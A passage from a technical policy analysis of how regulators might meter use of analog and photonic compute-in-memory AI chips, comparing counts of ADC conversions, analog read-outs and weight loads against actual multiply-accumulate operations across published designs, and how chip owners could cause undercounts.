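But the meter then needs the slice widths. An ADC measures only a column current, which doesn't show whether a four-bit cell is holding four bits or two. The control logic uses the widths to shift each partial result by the right number of places before adding it, and a meter inside the chip could read those shifts. An owner with access to the firmware could try to misreport them, or have the chip output the partial results and combine them elsewhere, so protection would depend on firmware verification. Petrie's design also requires firmware rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with a known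 weakness.

### Designs that convert less often

*RAELLA* (Andrulis, Emer and Sze, 2023) expresses a network's ADC energy as the product of four factors: energy per conversion, conversions per MAC, MACs per network, and the inverse of the share of rows in use. The product of the last three is the number of conversions, which this meter would record. Fewer conversions therefore lower both the charge and the electricity bill.

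RAELLA is a simulated design that starts from an 8-bit version of ISAAC and changes it in three steps. Andrulis and colleagues report the conversions per MAC after each step. The table's last column and entire 16-bit row come from the formula above or from division.

| Design | Rows | Input slices × weight slices | Conversions per MAC | MACs per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAAC, 16-bit | 128 | 16 × 8 | 1 | 1 |
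| ISAAC, 8-bit | 128 | 8 × 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Larger arrays, centred weights | 512 | 8 × 4 | 0.063 | 16 |
| Weight slices chosen for each layer | 512 | 8 × 3 in most layers | 0.047 | 21 |
| Speculative input slices | 512 | about 3.3 × 3 | 0.018 | 56 |

The first step stores each weight as a difference from a central value. Positive and negative products then largely cancel in the column, which keeps the sum small enough for a 7-bit ADC even with four times as many rows. In the second step, software tests 108 ways of slicing each layer's weights and picks the one that uses the fewest slices while keeping errors within a set limit. At the highest noise level Andrulis and colleagues tested, most layers needed five weight slices instead of three, so a noisier chip would need more conversions to run the same network.

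The third step makes the count depend on the data. The core first tries wide input slices, three for each 8-bit input. If a column's sum exceeds the ADC's range, the core repeats that slice one bit at a time and converts only the columns that failed. About 2% of attempts fail, so a column needs 3.3 conversions on average instead of 8. Two owners running the same network on different inputs could therefore pay slightly different amounts.

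Together, the changes from 8-bit ISAAC to the final design reduce conversions about 14-fold, with little loss of accuracy. A factor of four comes from the larger array, which requires a new chip for which the regulator could set a new charge. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from slicing choices on the same array, some of which the software makes when it prepares a network. A regulator who set c from the third row of the table would undercharge the final design by a factor of 3.5.

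Counting by slice width would remove nearly all of this difference. RAELLA's usual weight slices and its wide input slices are both 4, 2 and 2 bits wide. Multiplying the widths for every pair of input and weight slices and adding the results gives (4 + 2 + 2) × (4 + 2 + 2) = 64 units, the same as for the unsliced product. The occasional repeats would add only about 4%.

Zeros are harder to handle. *Sorted Weight Sectioning for Energy-Efficient Unstructured Sparse DNNs on Compute-in-Memory Crossbars* (Farias and Kung, 2025) relies on most weights in a trained network being small. The arrays store each weight across eight columns, one bit per column. Sorting the weights by size groups the small ones, so their higher-bit columns are all zero and the core can skip converting them. In simulations of the image network ResNet-50 with 10-bit ADCs throughout, this reduced ADC energy by 75.7% and accuracy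 by 0.07 percentage points. If each conversion uses about the same energy, the core made roughly a quarter as many conversions.

The core still performs all of those multiplications, but a count weighted by slice width would fall about fourfold because it would include only the few columns that the core converts for a small weight. The unweighted count, at N MACs per conversion, still avoids undercounting here because each group of nonzero weights needs at least one conversion. Weighting by precision therefore treats sliced and unsliced cores more fairly but loses the guarantee against undercounting.

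Pruning, in which developers set many weights to zero, can raise the number of MACs per conversion above even the plain limit. Farias and Kung do not program rows whose weights are zero. On a version of the language model BERT with 90% of its weights pruned, sorting reduced ADC energy by 89.5%. On the reference core, an output with 4,096 inputs normally takes 16 conversions. With 90% of the weights at zero and the rest packed together, it would need only two. If multiplications by zero weights count as MACs, that is 2,048 MACs per conversion, eight times the plain limit.

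Whether this is an undercount depends on what the licence is for. The chip has not performed the missing products, and the owner could have trained a smaller network instead. The export rules use the dense rate, which would support counting the missing products, but they concern a chip's capacity rather than its use, which is what a licence meters. For a conversion meter, it is more workable to count only the products the array performs and accept a lower count for pruned networks.

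### What an owner could gain

Filling the rows needs no special access. It yields at most 256 MACs per unsliced conversion on the reference core, so it matters only if the regulator set c below 256.

Using fewer slices produces a larger undercount. If the owner runs a network with 4-bit inputs and weights, the sliced reference core needs 4 × 2 = 8 conversions instead of 32. With c set for 8-bit users, the meter undercounts by a factor of 4. If the charge depends on slice width, the owner is still charged a quarter as much, but the products are also a quarter as large in one-bit terms. Regulators would have to decide whether lower-precision training counts as less use. Many developers would choose lower precision anyway, to save time and energy.

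An owner who controls the configuration can also use wide slices with converters whose resolution is too low to read the full column sums. Andrulis and colleagues describe a case with 512 rows and 4-bit slices for both inputs and weights, where the column sums need 17 bits. Without further measures, the sums exceeded the range of a 7-bit ADC set to read the lowest bits 98% of the time. They also describe an earlier design, TIMELY, that discards the bits its converters can't read and relies on retraining the network to tolerate the loss. TIMELY makes up to 512 times fewer conversions per MAC than ISAAC, and after retraining it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on two image networks.

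Andrulis and colleagues regard retraining as a serious drawback because it is expensive and the training data may be private. Both problems apply to a customer who buys a finished model. But a limit on training is meant to cover companies that train their own models. Such a company has the data and could train for the hardware from the start, so loss of accuracy would deter it much less.

Owners may also be able to change the number of active rows. Some analog designs switch on as few as 16 rows at a time to keep the sums small, according to Andrulis and colleagues. If a chip had 128 rows and the regulator counted only 16, an owner who managed to switch on all of them would get eight times the work counted. The regulator should therefore count every row on the chip, whatever number the manufacturer recommends using.

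In all of these cases the owner gets at most N products from a conversion, so charging for N prevents them all. The 8-bit ISAAC design has 128-row arrays and gets 4 MACs per conversion, so this rule would charge its user 32 times the true amount. For RAELLA the charge would be about 9 times the true amount. If the slicing is fixed in hardware, the regulator can divide the charge by the number of slices without losing any protection, but chips that let software choose the slicing are harder to handle.

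### Small layers

Even on an unsliced core, counting a full column for every conversion overstates the number of MACs in layers with few inputs. The table applies the formula to the reference core, counting 256 MACs per conversion.

| Inputs to each output | Conversions per output | MACs per conversion | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 28.4 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
| 256 | 1 | 256 | 1 |
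| 257 | 2 | 128.5 | 1.99 |
| 300 | 2 | 150 | 1.71 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 256 | 1 |

The first row represents a depthwise layer, common in compact image networks, which applies a separate small filter to each channel of an image. With a 3 by 3 filter, each output depends on only nine inputs. Sun and colleagues found that small digital arrays outperform large analog ones on these layers because much of the analog array goes unused. RAELLA's large arrays have the same weakness on the compact networks MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2.

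For a layer with K inputs, where K is above 256, the overcharge factor is less than 1 + 256/K. It therefore stays below 2 and quickly approaches 1 as K grows. At 4,100 inputs it is about 1.06. Charging by the pass is less accurate. For a layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs, it would count 2.9 times the true number of MACs, compared with 1.71 times for the conversion meter, which does not charge for unread columns.

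Large language models rarely use the worst-affected layers, so exempting small chips, or setting a minimum allowance that covers ordinary use of compact networks, would probably resolve most complaints.

### Adding a count of inputs

Counting DAC samples could reduce overcounting on partly filled arrays. A pass that drives R rows and reads C columns can perform at most R × C products. For a layer with nine inputs, the meter would count only nine rows of a 256-row array.

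This only works if the meter multiplies the DAC and ADC sample counts for each pass. Suppose one pass drives 256 rows and reads 256 columns, and a second drives one row and reads one column. Together they use 257 DAC samples and 257 ADC samples to perform 65,537 MACs. If the first pass instead reads one column and the second reads 256, the sample totals are the same, but the core performs only 512 MACs.

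This correction is also only partly effective for depthwise layers. To save time, a core could pack the filters for 28 channels diagonally into one array, using 252 rows and 28 columns. Each column would contain nine useful weights and 243 zeros. The pass would perform 252 useful MACs, but the meter would count 252 × 28 = 7,056, only slightly fewer than the 7,168 it would count if it ignored how many rows were in use. Running the channels one at a time would make the count exact but would take 28 passes.

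DAC samples are also harder to count. ISAAC feeds in one bit at a time, so the "converter" on each row is just an inverter with no start or end signal, and the chip has about two million of them. The meter would have to count the values leaving the input register instead. It would also need a rule for zero inputs, since a core may skip them, as the one Farias and Kung describe does.

A DAC count also doesn't reliably track the ADC count. RAELLA's speculation reduces ADC conversions by about 60%, but the array makes eleven passes for each set of inputs instead of eight. If every pass drives the same rows, DAC samples go up by 38%. Turning speculation on would therefore lower the measured use under an ADC meter and raise it under a DAC meter, for the same work.

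The DAC count is also a weaker limit on MACs. One DAC could drive matching rows in several arrays, and in a photonic core a splitter could send one modulated beam to many arrays. Each additional array increases the number of products per DAC sample without raising the DAC count, but the ADCs still have to read its columns.

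## Cores that convert rarely or not at all

The limit of N MACs per ADC conversion assumes that the core converts every column it uses on every pass. *HCiM* (Negi, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites a breakdown in which ADCs account for 58% of an analog core's energy and 81% of its area. To reduce this overhead, some designs add up several passes before converting, send results to the next array in analog form, or do without ordinary converters. A meter can still work on such a core if it can count some other event in place of the missing conversions.

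### Adding up before reading out

A detector or capacitor can collect charge over several passes before an ADC samples it. If a column with N rows accumulates over T passes, one conversion covers up to N × T products.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) proposes an optical core that works this way. The inputs arrive one after another as light pulses on a single channel. Each output has its own detector, which receives these pulses along with a second train of pulses carrying that output's weights. At each step the detector multiplies one input by one weight and adds the resulting charge to what it has already collected. The circuit reads the charge only after the last pulse, so N is 1 and T is the number of inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs would need one conversion per output, compared with sixteen on the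 reference core.

The weights also have to pass through modulators, so a meter could count weight values too. For a single input vector, a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 16.8 million weight values, one for every MAC. But optics can split each weight pulse among several sets of detectors that handle different input vectors. With a batch of 100 vectors, each weight value accounts for 100 MACs. Hamerly and colleagues recommend sharing weights because generating them takes a lot of energy, so in practice a cap on weight values would only loosely limit the number of MACs.

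Accumulation gains an owner much less if the weights stay fixed. Adding the results of several passes through the same weights gives

Wx<sub>1</sub> + Wx<sub>2</sub> + … + Wx<sub>T</sub> = W(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>T</sub>)

and the owner could get the same answer from one pass by adding the inputs first. (Accumulating the bit slices of one input does save conversions, but it never takes the total above N network MACs.) To beat the limit, the core has to change the weights between passes or switch the column to other cells. T should therefore be the number of different weight blocks that a column can apply before the core reads it.

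On some chips the owner can choose how many rows each column adds up. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a 14-nanometre IBM chip with 34 arrays, called tiles. In the simplest arrangement, each column adds up 512 rows. A tile can also hold two sets of weights that take turns charging the same capacitor, which makes 1,024 rows, and two such tiles can share their capacitors, which makes 2,048. A meter that counted 512 MACs per column would undercount by a factor of 4 in the largest arrangement.

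### Passing results from array to array

The output of one layer of a network is usually the input to the next, so a core can save conversions by passing that output on in analog form. *Straightforward data transfer in a blockwise dataflow* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated design called LINKAGE that does this. A small circuit on each column resets a capacitor, charges it with the column current, and uses the stored voltage to drive a row of the next array. Each step takes 10 nanoseconds. The circuit also sets negative values to zero, which is the only operation many networks need between layers.

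LINKAGE makes only one such transfer before ADCs digitise the result. It runs the network's layers in pairs, partly because the results have to reach a digital buffer that the rest of the chip can use. Pairing also limits the number of weight copies needed. In an image network, one output of the second layer depends on a patch of outputs from the first, and LINKAGE computes the whole patch at once by keeping several copies of the first layer's weights, nine for a 3 by 3 patch. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of copies would grow exponentially with longer chains.

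IBM's chip can build longer chains because its tiles pass values to each other as the lengths of electrical pulses. At the end of a pass, all of a tile's columns receive a ramp, a voltage that steadily rises or falls. A comparator on each column ends that column's pulse when the ramp reaches the voltage on the column's capacitor. The pulses can go straight into the rows of another tile. They become digital only if the chip routes them to one of six output pads, where counters measure their length.

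Ambrogio and colleagues ran a complete three-layer network for recognising spoken keywords in this way. Its layers have 1,024, 512 and 512 inputs, and the last produces 12 outputs, so one run takes about 793,000 MACs. A meter that assigned 1,024 MACs to each of the 12 outputs would record 12,288, which is too low by a factor of more than 60. If it assigned 1,024 to each of the 512 counters at the pad, including those without a useful result, its total would be too low by a factor of only 1.5.

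Equal layers make the effect of the chain easier to see. Suppose six reference arrays form a chain that the chip digitises only at the end:

| | Digitised after every layer | Digitised only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 393,216 | 393,216 |
| ADC conversions | 1,536 | 256 |
| MACs per conversion | 256 | 1,536 |

A meter set to 256 MACs per conversion would undercount the chain's MACs by a factor of 6. Counting DAC conversions wouldn't fix this, because the chain also has only 256 digital inputs.

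The meter could instead count analog read-outs. An IBM tile must run its ramp before it can send its results anywhere, and a LINKAGE column must close a switch to drive the next array. Counting these events column by column would bring the six-layer chain back to 256 MACs per event, the same as if it had converted after every layer. When a layer is too large for one array, LINKAGE joins columns from several arrays so that their currents add on one wire. N must therefore include all the rows that the hardware can join.

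### Comparators and borrowed memory

Some designs described as "ADC-less" still digitize every column's sum. Negi and colleagues simulate a design that replaces each ADC with comparators, which detect only whether the sum is positive or negative or, in a second version, positive, negative or close to zero. To make up for the lost detail, developers train the network with these coarse sums, and digital logic adds or subtracts a stored scale factor for each sum.

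A comparator's decision is effectively a one-bit conversion. Each decision still covers one column for one pass, so the limit of N MACs holds as long as the meter counts decisions. The three-valued version uses two comparators per column, and their two decisions should together count as one read-out. As with ordinary ADCs, the count should not depend on resolution. Digital additions are a poor measure of use because the logic skips sums that round to zero.

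The coarse sums lowered a small image network's accuracy from 92.3% with 7-bit ADCs to 88.8% with three-valued sums and 86.3% with two-valued ones. A wider network lost less than two percentage points in either case.

Other designs use the memory itself for conversion. Nasrin, Hashem and colleagues, in *Memory-Immersed Collaborative Digitization for Area-Efficient Compute-in-Memory Deep Learning*, built a 65-nanometre test chip in which one array multiplies while its neighbour supplies the trial voltages for a successive-approximation conversion, and then the two swap roles. The chip has no separate ADC for a meter to monitor, but a comparator and a controller still produce a digital number for each sum.

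The meter should count those finished numbers. Counting comparisons would be less reliable, because most sums are small, and a search that tries small values first needs about 3.7 comparisons for a 5-bit result instead of 5. A meter that assumed 5 comparisons per result would undercount the results by a factor of about 1.35. Counting active arrays would overcount, because an array does no multiplication while it helps its neighbour convert.

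### Networks that stay in light

An optical network can run several layers without a digital read-out between them. *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) describes one with three layers. Six modulators encode the inputs, and a mesh of interferometers multiplies them by a 6 by 6 matrix. Between layers, six small devices apply the nonlinear step. Each diverts part of the light to a photodiode, whose current tunes a microring that controls how much of the remaining light gets through. Only the six outputs of the third layer become digital.

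The network performs 108 multiplications for six outputs, or 18 per output, compared with 6 for a single layer. The photodiodes between layers carry a continuous current, so there is no obvious event to count there. But the chip's layout fixes the number of layers, and software cannot add more, so a regulator could count 18 MACs for each output, or in general the number of inputs times the number of layers. This would undercount on a chip that let light circulate through the same mesh more than once. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues mention such recirculating meshes as a possible extension.

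The meter would also record training on this chip. To adjust the weights, the team ran all 540 training examples through the network three times per round and digitised the outputs to calculate the error.

Loss of light makes the approach hard to scale. Only about a tenth of the light from the fibre reached the detectors. Each interferometer lost 0.22 decibels, and each six-input mesh lost six times that, or 1.32 decibels. If the loss kept growing in proportion to the number of inputs, a mesh with 256 inputs would lose about 56 decibels per layer and let through roughly one part in 400,000 of the light. Larger networks of this type would need much better components, or amplifiers between the layers.

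### Circuits that settle to an answer

Feedback circuits are the hardest case for a conversion meter. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built at Microsoft in which light from 16 tiny LEDs passes through a 16 by 16 grid of weights to 16 detectors. Analog electronics process the signals and drive the LEDs again. Each trip round this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and no clock separates one trip from the next. An ADC reads the signals only after they have circulated long enough to stop changing.

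For image classification, the loop needs about nine trips, or 2,304 MACs. If the ADC read each of the 16 signals once and the meter charged 16 MACs per reading, it would record 256 MACs, an undercount by a factor of 9. The team actually sampled for 6.4 microseconds to average out noise, which makes 40 readings per signal, so the same meter would record 10,240 MACs, more than four times the true figure. In optimisation problems, the loop ran for 1,000 to 1,500 trips before a read-out. The number of readings therefore gives almost no information about the amount of work. The ADC took about one reading for every eight trips, so it would have to sample faster to detect individual trips.

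The machine does have an electronic switch that opens and closes the loop, so a meter could record how long the loop stays closed. But Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that duration alone is not a meaningful measure of effort, because engineers can speed up any system governed by differential equations by rescaling time. They prefer a theoretical measure, the length of the path that the system's variables trace on the way to the answer, which stays the same at any speed. A meter would have to follow every signal continuously to measure this length.

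Equation solvers raise the further question of whether to count the MACs a digital method would need, even though the circuit doesn't perform them. Sun, Pedretti and colleagues (2019), in *Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays*, described arrays that solve a system of equations when connected in a feedback loop. A standard digital method needs about N<sup>3</sup>/3 MACs for N equations, which is 5.6 million for 256. The array delivers 256 numbers, so if those MACs were counted, each conversion would represent nearly 22,000 of them, about 85 times the usual limit. *Memristive Linear Algebra* (2024) also disputes the phrase "one step" because the device has to perform several operations, including storing the N<sup>2</sup> entries of the matrix.

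A more precise solver from Peking University probably converts more often. It starts with a low-precision analog inversion (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*). According to ENTECH Online's *Revolutionizing Matrix Solving*, it then refines the answer through repeated high-precision multiplications that use bit slicing. Cores normally recombine bit slices digitally, so each round of refinement would involve conversions that a meter could count. These solvers are probably a side issue for AI chip licences for now, since most of the computation in neural networks is multiplication.

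### What noise and memory prevent

Longer analog chains cause larger undercounts, so it matters how long a chain can be and still be useful. If every layer adds the same amount of random noise and passes on what it receives, six layers have √6, or about 2.4, times the noise of one. This reduces precision by about 1.3 bits, which many networks could tolerate. In LINKAGE, a transfer shifts the voltage by at most 0.5 millivolts out of a 200-millivolt range.

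Real errors can build up faster than this. Ambrogio and colleagues also ran a much larger speech-transcription network, with 45 million weights spread over five chips. Each layer was accurate enough when it was the only one running on the chip. With all the layers on the chips, the share of words transcribed wrongly rose from 7.5% to 9.3% even after corrections, and the increase from layer to layer was steeper than the team expected from the single-layer results. The chips digitised the results between these layers, but this did not prevent the errors from building up, because an ADC stops a signal from degrading further without removing the errors already in it.

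A regulator can rely less on noise for protection against the other designs. Wide layers average out random errors, and the larger network in simulations by Hamerly and colleagues needed less light per MAC. A loop that settles to a stable answer also corrects small disturbances as it runs.

Memory is a harder obstacle to overcome in large language models. In the attention step, a Transformer compares each new word with stored values from earlier ones. Analog voltages on a capacitor fade within milliseconds, and Ambrogio and colleagues consider digitisation necessary for attention. Digitising there splits the network into short analog stretches.

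Counting conversions could miss a lot of work even if only a short stretch of computation runs without them. Between attention steps, a Transformer typically has two large matrices in a row. Suppose the first turns 4,096 inputs into 16,384 outputs and the second turns those back into 4,096. With 256-row arrays that convert every column, the pair needs 524,288 conversions per input vector. If the hardware could add the partial sums and apply the nonlinear step in analog form, it would need only 4,096, or 128 times fewer. No design described here comes close, since the second matrix would need columns of 16,384 rows and IBM's longest have 2,048.

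The networks run so far are small, and several results come from simulation:

| Design | Built or simulated | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Hamerly and colleagues | Simulated | Digit recognition, about 1.8 million weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated | ResNet-50 on small images |
| Negi and colleagues | Simulated | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
| Nasrin and colleagues | Built | Digit recognition, on a chip with four 16 by 32 arrays |
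| Ambrogio and colleagues | Built | 0.8 million weights without conversion between layers, 45 million with it |
| Bandyopadhyay and colleagues | Built | 132 adjustable parameters |
| Kalinin and colleagues | Built | 256 weights, or 4,096 as sixteen networks run in turn |

Kalinin and colleagues envision machines with up to 2 billion weights, built from as many as 1,000 optical modules. In their current image classifier, the digital layers before and after the loop perform about 12,700 MACs, over five times as many as the loop itself. Commercial photonic hardware also relies on electronics. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* describes the processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence as hybrids that modulate inputs optically and accumulate results electronically.

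### Setting a charge for each design

A regulator could respond by certifying each design separately. A laboratory would determine the most MACs that can accompany one conversion on that chip, and each conversion would count as that many under the licence. This suits hardware with a fixed structure. The three-layer optical network would be counted at 18 MACs per output, and the six-layer chain at 1,536 per conversion. These counts could never be too low, and they would be exact when the hardware is fully used.

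Reconfigurable chips are harder to certify. On IBM's chip, a programmable controller in each tile sets how many rows are added up and where the results go. The chip holds 17.8 million weights. If all of them contributed to a single set of 512 digitised outputs, each output would represent 34,816 MACs. If an owner digitised the outputs of every 1,024-row layer, each would represent only 1,024 MACs, so a rate set for the worst case would overstate that owner's MACs by a factor of 34. If results could return to a tile they had already passed through, the MACs per output would have no upper limit to certify.

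Which event the meter counts matters more here than which rate it applies. If the meter counted every tile's read-outs, including those that stay analog, the certified maximum would be 2,048 MACs per column and the minimum for a full column 512, so the meter could overcount full columns by at most a factor of 4. The regulator could reduce this further by allowing only signed controller programs and certifying a rate for each, but the meter would then depend on the security of the firmware. Ambrogio and colleagues made the controllers programmable largely for flexibility in testing, so a commercial version might use fixed sequences.

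The certified rate, like the number of rows, has to account for every use the hardware permits. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* describes NeuRRAM, a fully reconfigurable chip with 48 cores that each have 65,536 memory devices and 256 neuron circuits. If the wiring allowed undigitised results to pass through all 48 cores in turn, the safe rate per conversion would be 48 times the rate for one core, even if no customer used the chip that way.

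No rate per read-out would work well for Microsoft's machine, because the same hardware makes nine trips round the loop for one task and 1,500 for another. A certifier could instead count 256 MACs for every 20 nanoseconds that the loop stays closed, but would need to revise that rate for any version with faster components.

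## Counting weight-loading events

Every core needs weights, including cores that seldom convert their results, so a meter could count how often new weights enter an array. Recording these writes should be easy because digital logic controls most of them and they usually happen far less often than conversions. But a core can keep multiplying by the same weights for as long as its owner likes, so a low count doesn't rule out heavy use.

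### Which writes count as a load

This meter should count block replacements, in which the core overwrites the weights in an array with different ones. Many memories do this with programming pulses, short bursts of voltage that each raise or lower the conductance of one cell. A write-and-verify loop checks the cell after each pulse. Two other operations also change the array's contents but leave the owner with the same model. A refresh restores values that have faded, and a recalibration corrects for errors in the hardware.

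*Hamun* (Sabri, Riera and González, 2025) describes the usual procedure for writing resistive memory (ReRAM). The controller works through the array row by row, and each pulse in the loop is stronger than the last. Raising and lowering conductance require opposite voltages, so each row needs two steps. The 256-row reference core would need 512 steps for one load.

All the common ways of storing weights support block replacement, but they differ in which other operations they support. The table shows the general pattern, though individual designs can vary.

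| Weight storage | Pulses with verification | Refresh | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static memory (SRAM) | No | Not while the power is on | Converters only |
| Flash | Yes, after an erase | Rarely | Occasional |
| Phase-change memory | Yes | Sometimes, because conductance drifts | Regular |
| Resistive memory | Yes, after a one-time "forming" step | Sometimes, because conductance drifts | Regular |
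| Optical phase shifters (heaters or electric fields) | No, though the controller may measure the light and adjust | Only if capacitors hold the control voltages | Frequent, and changes the weight settings themselves |

Control logic can distinguish these operations. In the Delft University of Technology thesis *Controll processors for CIM accelerators*, Ning (2025) designs a ReRAM tile with separate operations for writing, reading, verifying and multiplying. Its verification unit finds cells that hold the wrong value, rewrites only those and checks them again. If a cell still fails, the unit disables the whole row and switches to a spare one. A meter should not count these repairs.

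*Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (2026) describes a controller for an 8 by 8 array that counts the programming pulses it delivers and stores the count in a register that software can read but not write. The register appears to be only eight bits wide, so a licence meter would need a much larger one that also kept its total between jobs.

Pulses are a poor unit for metering, however. The same controller can make a pulse last anywhere from 20 nanoseconds to about 10 microseconds, so an owner might lower the count by using a few long pulses instead of many short ones. It would be better to count the cells that receive a new target value, however many pulses each one takes, and divide by the number of cells in the array. Counting only completed blocks would miss an owner who rewrote all but one row of a block.

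### Multiplications per load

Suppose that B input vectors pass through the reference core between one load and the next, each in a single pass. Then

MACs per load = 65,536 × B

| Input vectors between loads | MACs per load | Most loads per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.55 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 10,000 |
| 8.64 × 10<sup>11</sup> (weights stay for a day) | 5.66 × 10<sup>16</sup> | None after the first |

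The last column assumes writing weights takes no time. If each of the 512 steps took a microsecond, one load would take as long as 5,120 passes, and a core that loaded new weights before every pass would spend 99.98% of its time writing. Owners therefore have a strong reason to make B large even if nobody meters them.

The third row shows the main objection to this meter. If the charge is set at 65.5 million MACs per load, which is right for B = 1,000, an owner at B = 1 is charged for 1,000 times the work done. An owner who leaves the weights in place for a day does 864 million times the work charged. No choice of charge can fix this, because the number of MACs per load has no maximum. A rule that forced a reload after a set number of passes would create a maximum, but enforcing it would require counting passes, and the licence could then charge for passes instead.

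Volatile weights are a partial exception. If a core stores its weights as charge on capacitors and must restore them every 10 milliseconds, at most 100,000 passes, or 6.55 billion MACs, fit between refreshes. Counting refreshes would then give an upper bound on use, but only because the count measures elapsed time.

B also depends on the type of layer. Sun and colleagues point out that fully connected layers reuse no weights within a single inference, while convolutional layers apply the same filter at many positions in an image. The next table gives the MACs per load for three layers they tested, calculated from the layers' dimensions for a single reference array that loads each block once.

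| Layer | Weights | Loads | Vectors per load | MACs per load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 640 inputs to 128 outputs | 81,920 | 3 | 1 | 27,307 |
| Pointwise, 64 to 64 channels | 4,096 | 1 | 144 | 589,824 |
| 3 by 3 convolution, 16 to 16 channels | 2,304 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,359,296 |

The convolution does about 29 times as many MACs in total as the fully connected layer, but the meter would record only one weight load for the convolution and three for the fully connected layer.

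### Models too large for the chip

The count is a better measure of use when a model does not fit on the chip. Most early ReRAM designs assume the chip has enough cells for every weight, so it writes each weight once and then only reads it. *ARAS* (2024) drops this assumption. Its chip computes one layer while writing the weights of the next, so it can run a network of any size but has to repeat the writes on every run.

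A language model with 7 billion weights would fill 106,812 reference arrays. A chip with 50,000 arrays would have to load at least about 56,800 blocks each time it ran the model, even if it kept the other blocks in place. It could process several inputs together during each run, as the chip in *Hamun* does. Sabri and colleagues note that the size of the on-chip buffer for partial results limits how many inputs fit in one batch. A regulator could use that limit to set a maximum for B if the chip couldn't keep partial results in off-chip memory.

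A chip with 106,812 arrays would load the model once, and the meter would record no further loading events. The meter's usefulness for inference therefore depends on whether manufacturers build chips that hold the whole model. Sabri and colleagues argue that enlarging chips to hold the largest models wastes area and power. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, instead proposes keeping the whole model in the arrays, on the grounds that analog arrays suit language models because most of the computation is multiplication by weights that never change.

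Even then, attention could add to the count. A chip that computes attention in its arrays has to write new numbers there, called keys and values, as the text grows. With 32 layers, and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, every new token (a word or part of one) would add 262,144 numbers, enough to fill four blocks. The meter's count would then be roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the chip handled attention in digital logic instead, the meter would record nothing.

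### Training on the array

Training changes the weights repeatedly, so a meter that counts writes seems better suited to it than to inference. Engineers have developed ways to make these changes inside the array.

*In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) describes how to update a whole array in parallel. The controller sends random streams of pulses along the rows and columns. The chance of a pulse depends on the input for each row and on the output error for each column. In the usual version, a cell changes only when pulses arrive on both its row and its column at once. If the row carries a pulse in 20% of time slots and the column in 10%, the two coincide in about 2%. The average weight change is therefore proportional to input times error, as gradient-based training requires.

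This makes individual writes hard to count. The reference core has 512 lines that a counter could monitor but 65,536 cells that might change. The cells also have no target values, so a meter would have to count update commands or pulses rather than new targets. But the number of pulses doesn't show how far a weight has moved. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) measured ReRAM cells meant for both training and inference, and found that identical pulses changed different cells by different amounts, and the same cell by different amounts at different times.

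Current demonstrations are small. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained ReRAM arrays of up to 8,064 cells to distinguish four kinds of bear. Each weight was the difference between the conductances of two cells, and a single weak pulse to one of them moved the weight up or down. A two-layer network reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 93.8% in software. The chip stored and updated this network's weights, but a computer did the multiplications using the measured conductances. Only a single-layer version, which averaged 69.5%, did its multiplications in the array.

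Their experiments also show why training is harder than inference on this hardware. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends errors backwards through the network, so the array must work in both directions and the chip must store intermediate results. Training both layers at once worked badly because random errors in one layer's updates disturbed the other's, so the team had to train them one at a time. Two methods that need only forward passes did about as well as backpropagation on this task.

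Evidence for photonic training is more limited. Englund's slide presentation *Photonics for AI* (2025) reports 92.7% accuracy for a network trained on optical hardware, the same as a digital model with the same number of weights. Englund cites work by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose three-layer chip processed all 540 training examples in each run. If they changed the settings before each run, the chip performed 58,320 multiplications per change, so B was 540 for this small chip even during training.

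### Telling training from inference

A model whose weights stay resident adds no weight-loading events while it runs. This could suit a licence that aims only at training, since owners would run finished models freely and pay when the weights changed. But the count alone can't distinguish training from inference, and it can even be higher for inference.

With the 7-billion-weight model, a chip that has 50,000 arrays and serves a single user loads about 56,800 blocks for each token. A chip that has room for every weight and trains the model, updating all the blocks after each million tokens, makes 106,812 loads per million tokens, or about 0.1 per token. The inference chip therefore loads over 500,000 times as many blocks per token as the training chip.

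The content of the loads would reveal more. If the meter computed a cryptographic fingerprint of each block of weights, the same fingerprints would repeat during inference, while training would produce new ones. An owner could easily make inference look like training by altering a few weights, but would gain nothing from it. Making training look like inference would require different weights with the same fingerprint, which a good cryptographic function prevents. Fingerprints could also show which model was running, if the regulator had a record of that model's blocks in the same format.

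On-array training leaves no digital block to fingerprint, but the type of write can help distinguish it from loading a finished model. Loading normally involves write-and-verify loops, while training tends to use single pulses without checks. A meter inside the controller could record which mode the owner used.

Much of the work of training can still happen without any writes. Renaudineau and colleagues took a network already trained on images, left it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its outputs. On a chip that held both parts, most of the multiplications would use fixed weights. Reinforcement learning also runs the model many times between updates to generate attempts. An owner can also train on another machine and load only the final weights onto the analog chip. *Spiking Neural Networks for Inference and Learning* (2019) calls this full offline training and contrasts it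 with online training, which updates the devices throughout. With offline training, a write meter on the analog chip would record one load per array, and the training would appear only on the meters of the machine that did it.

### What an owner could gain

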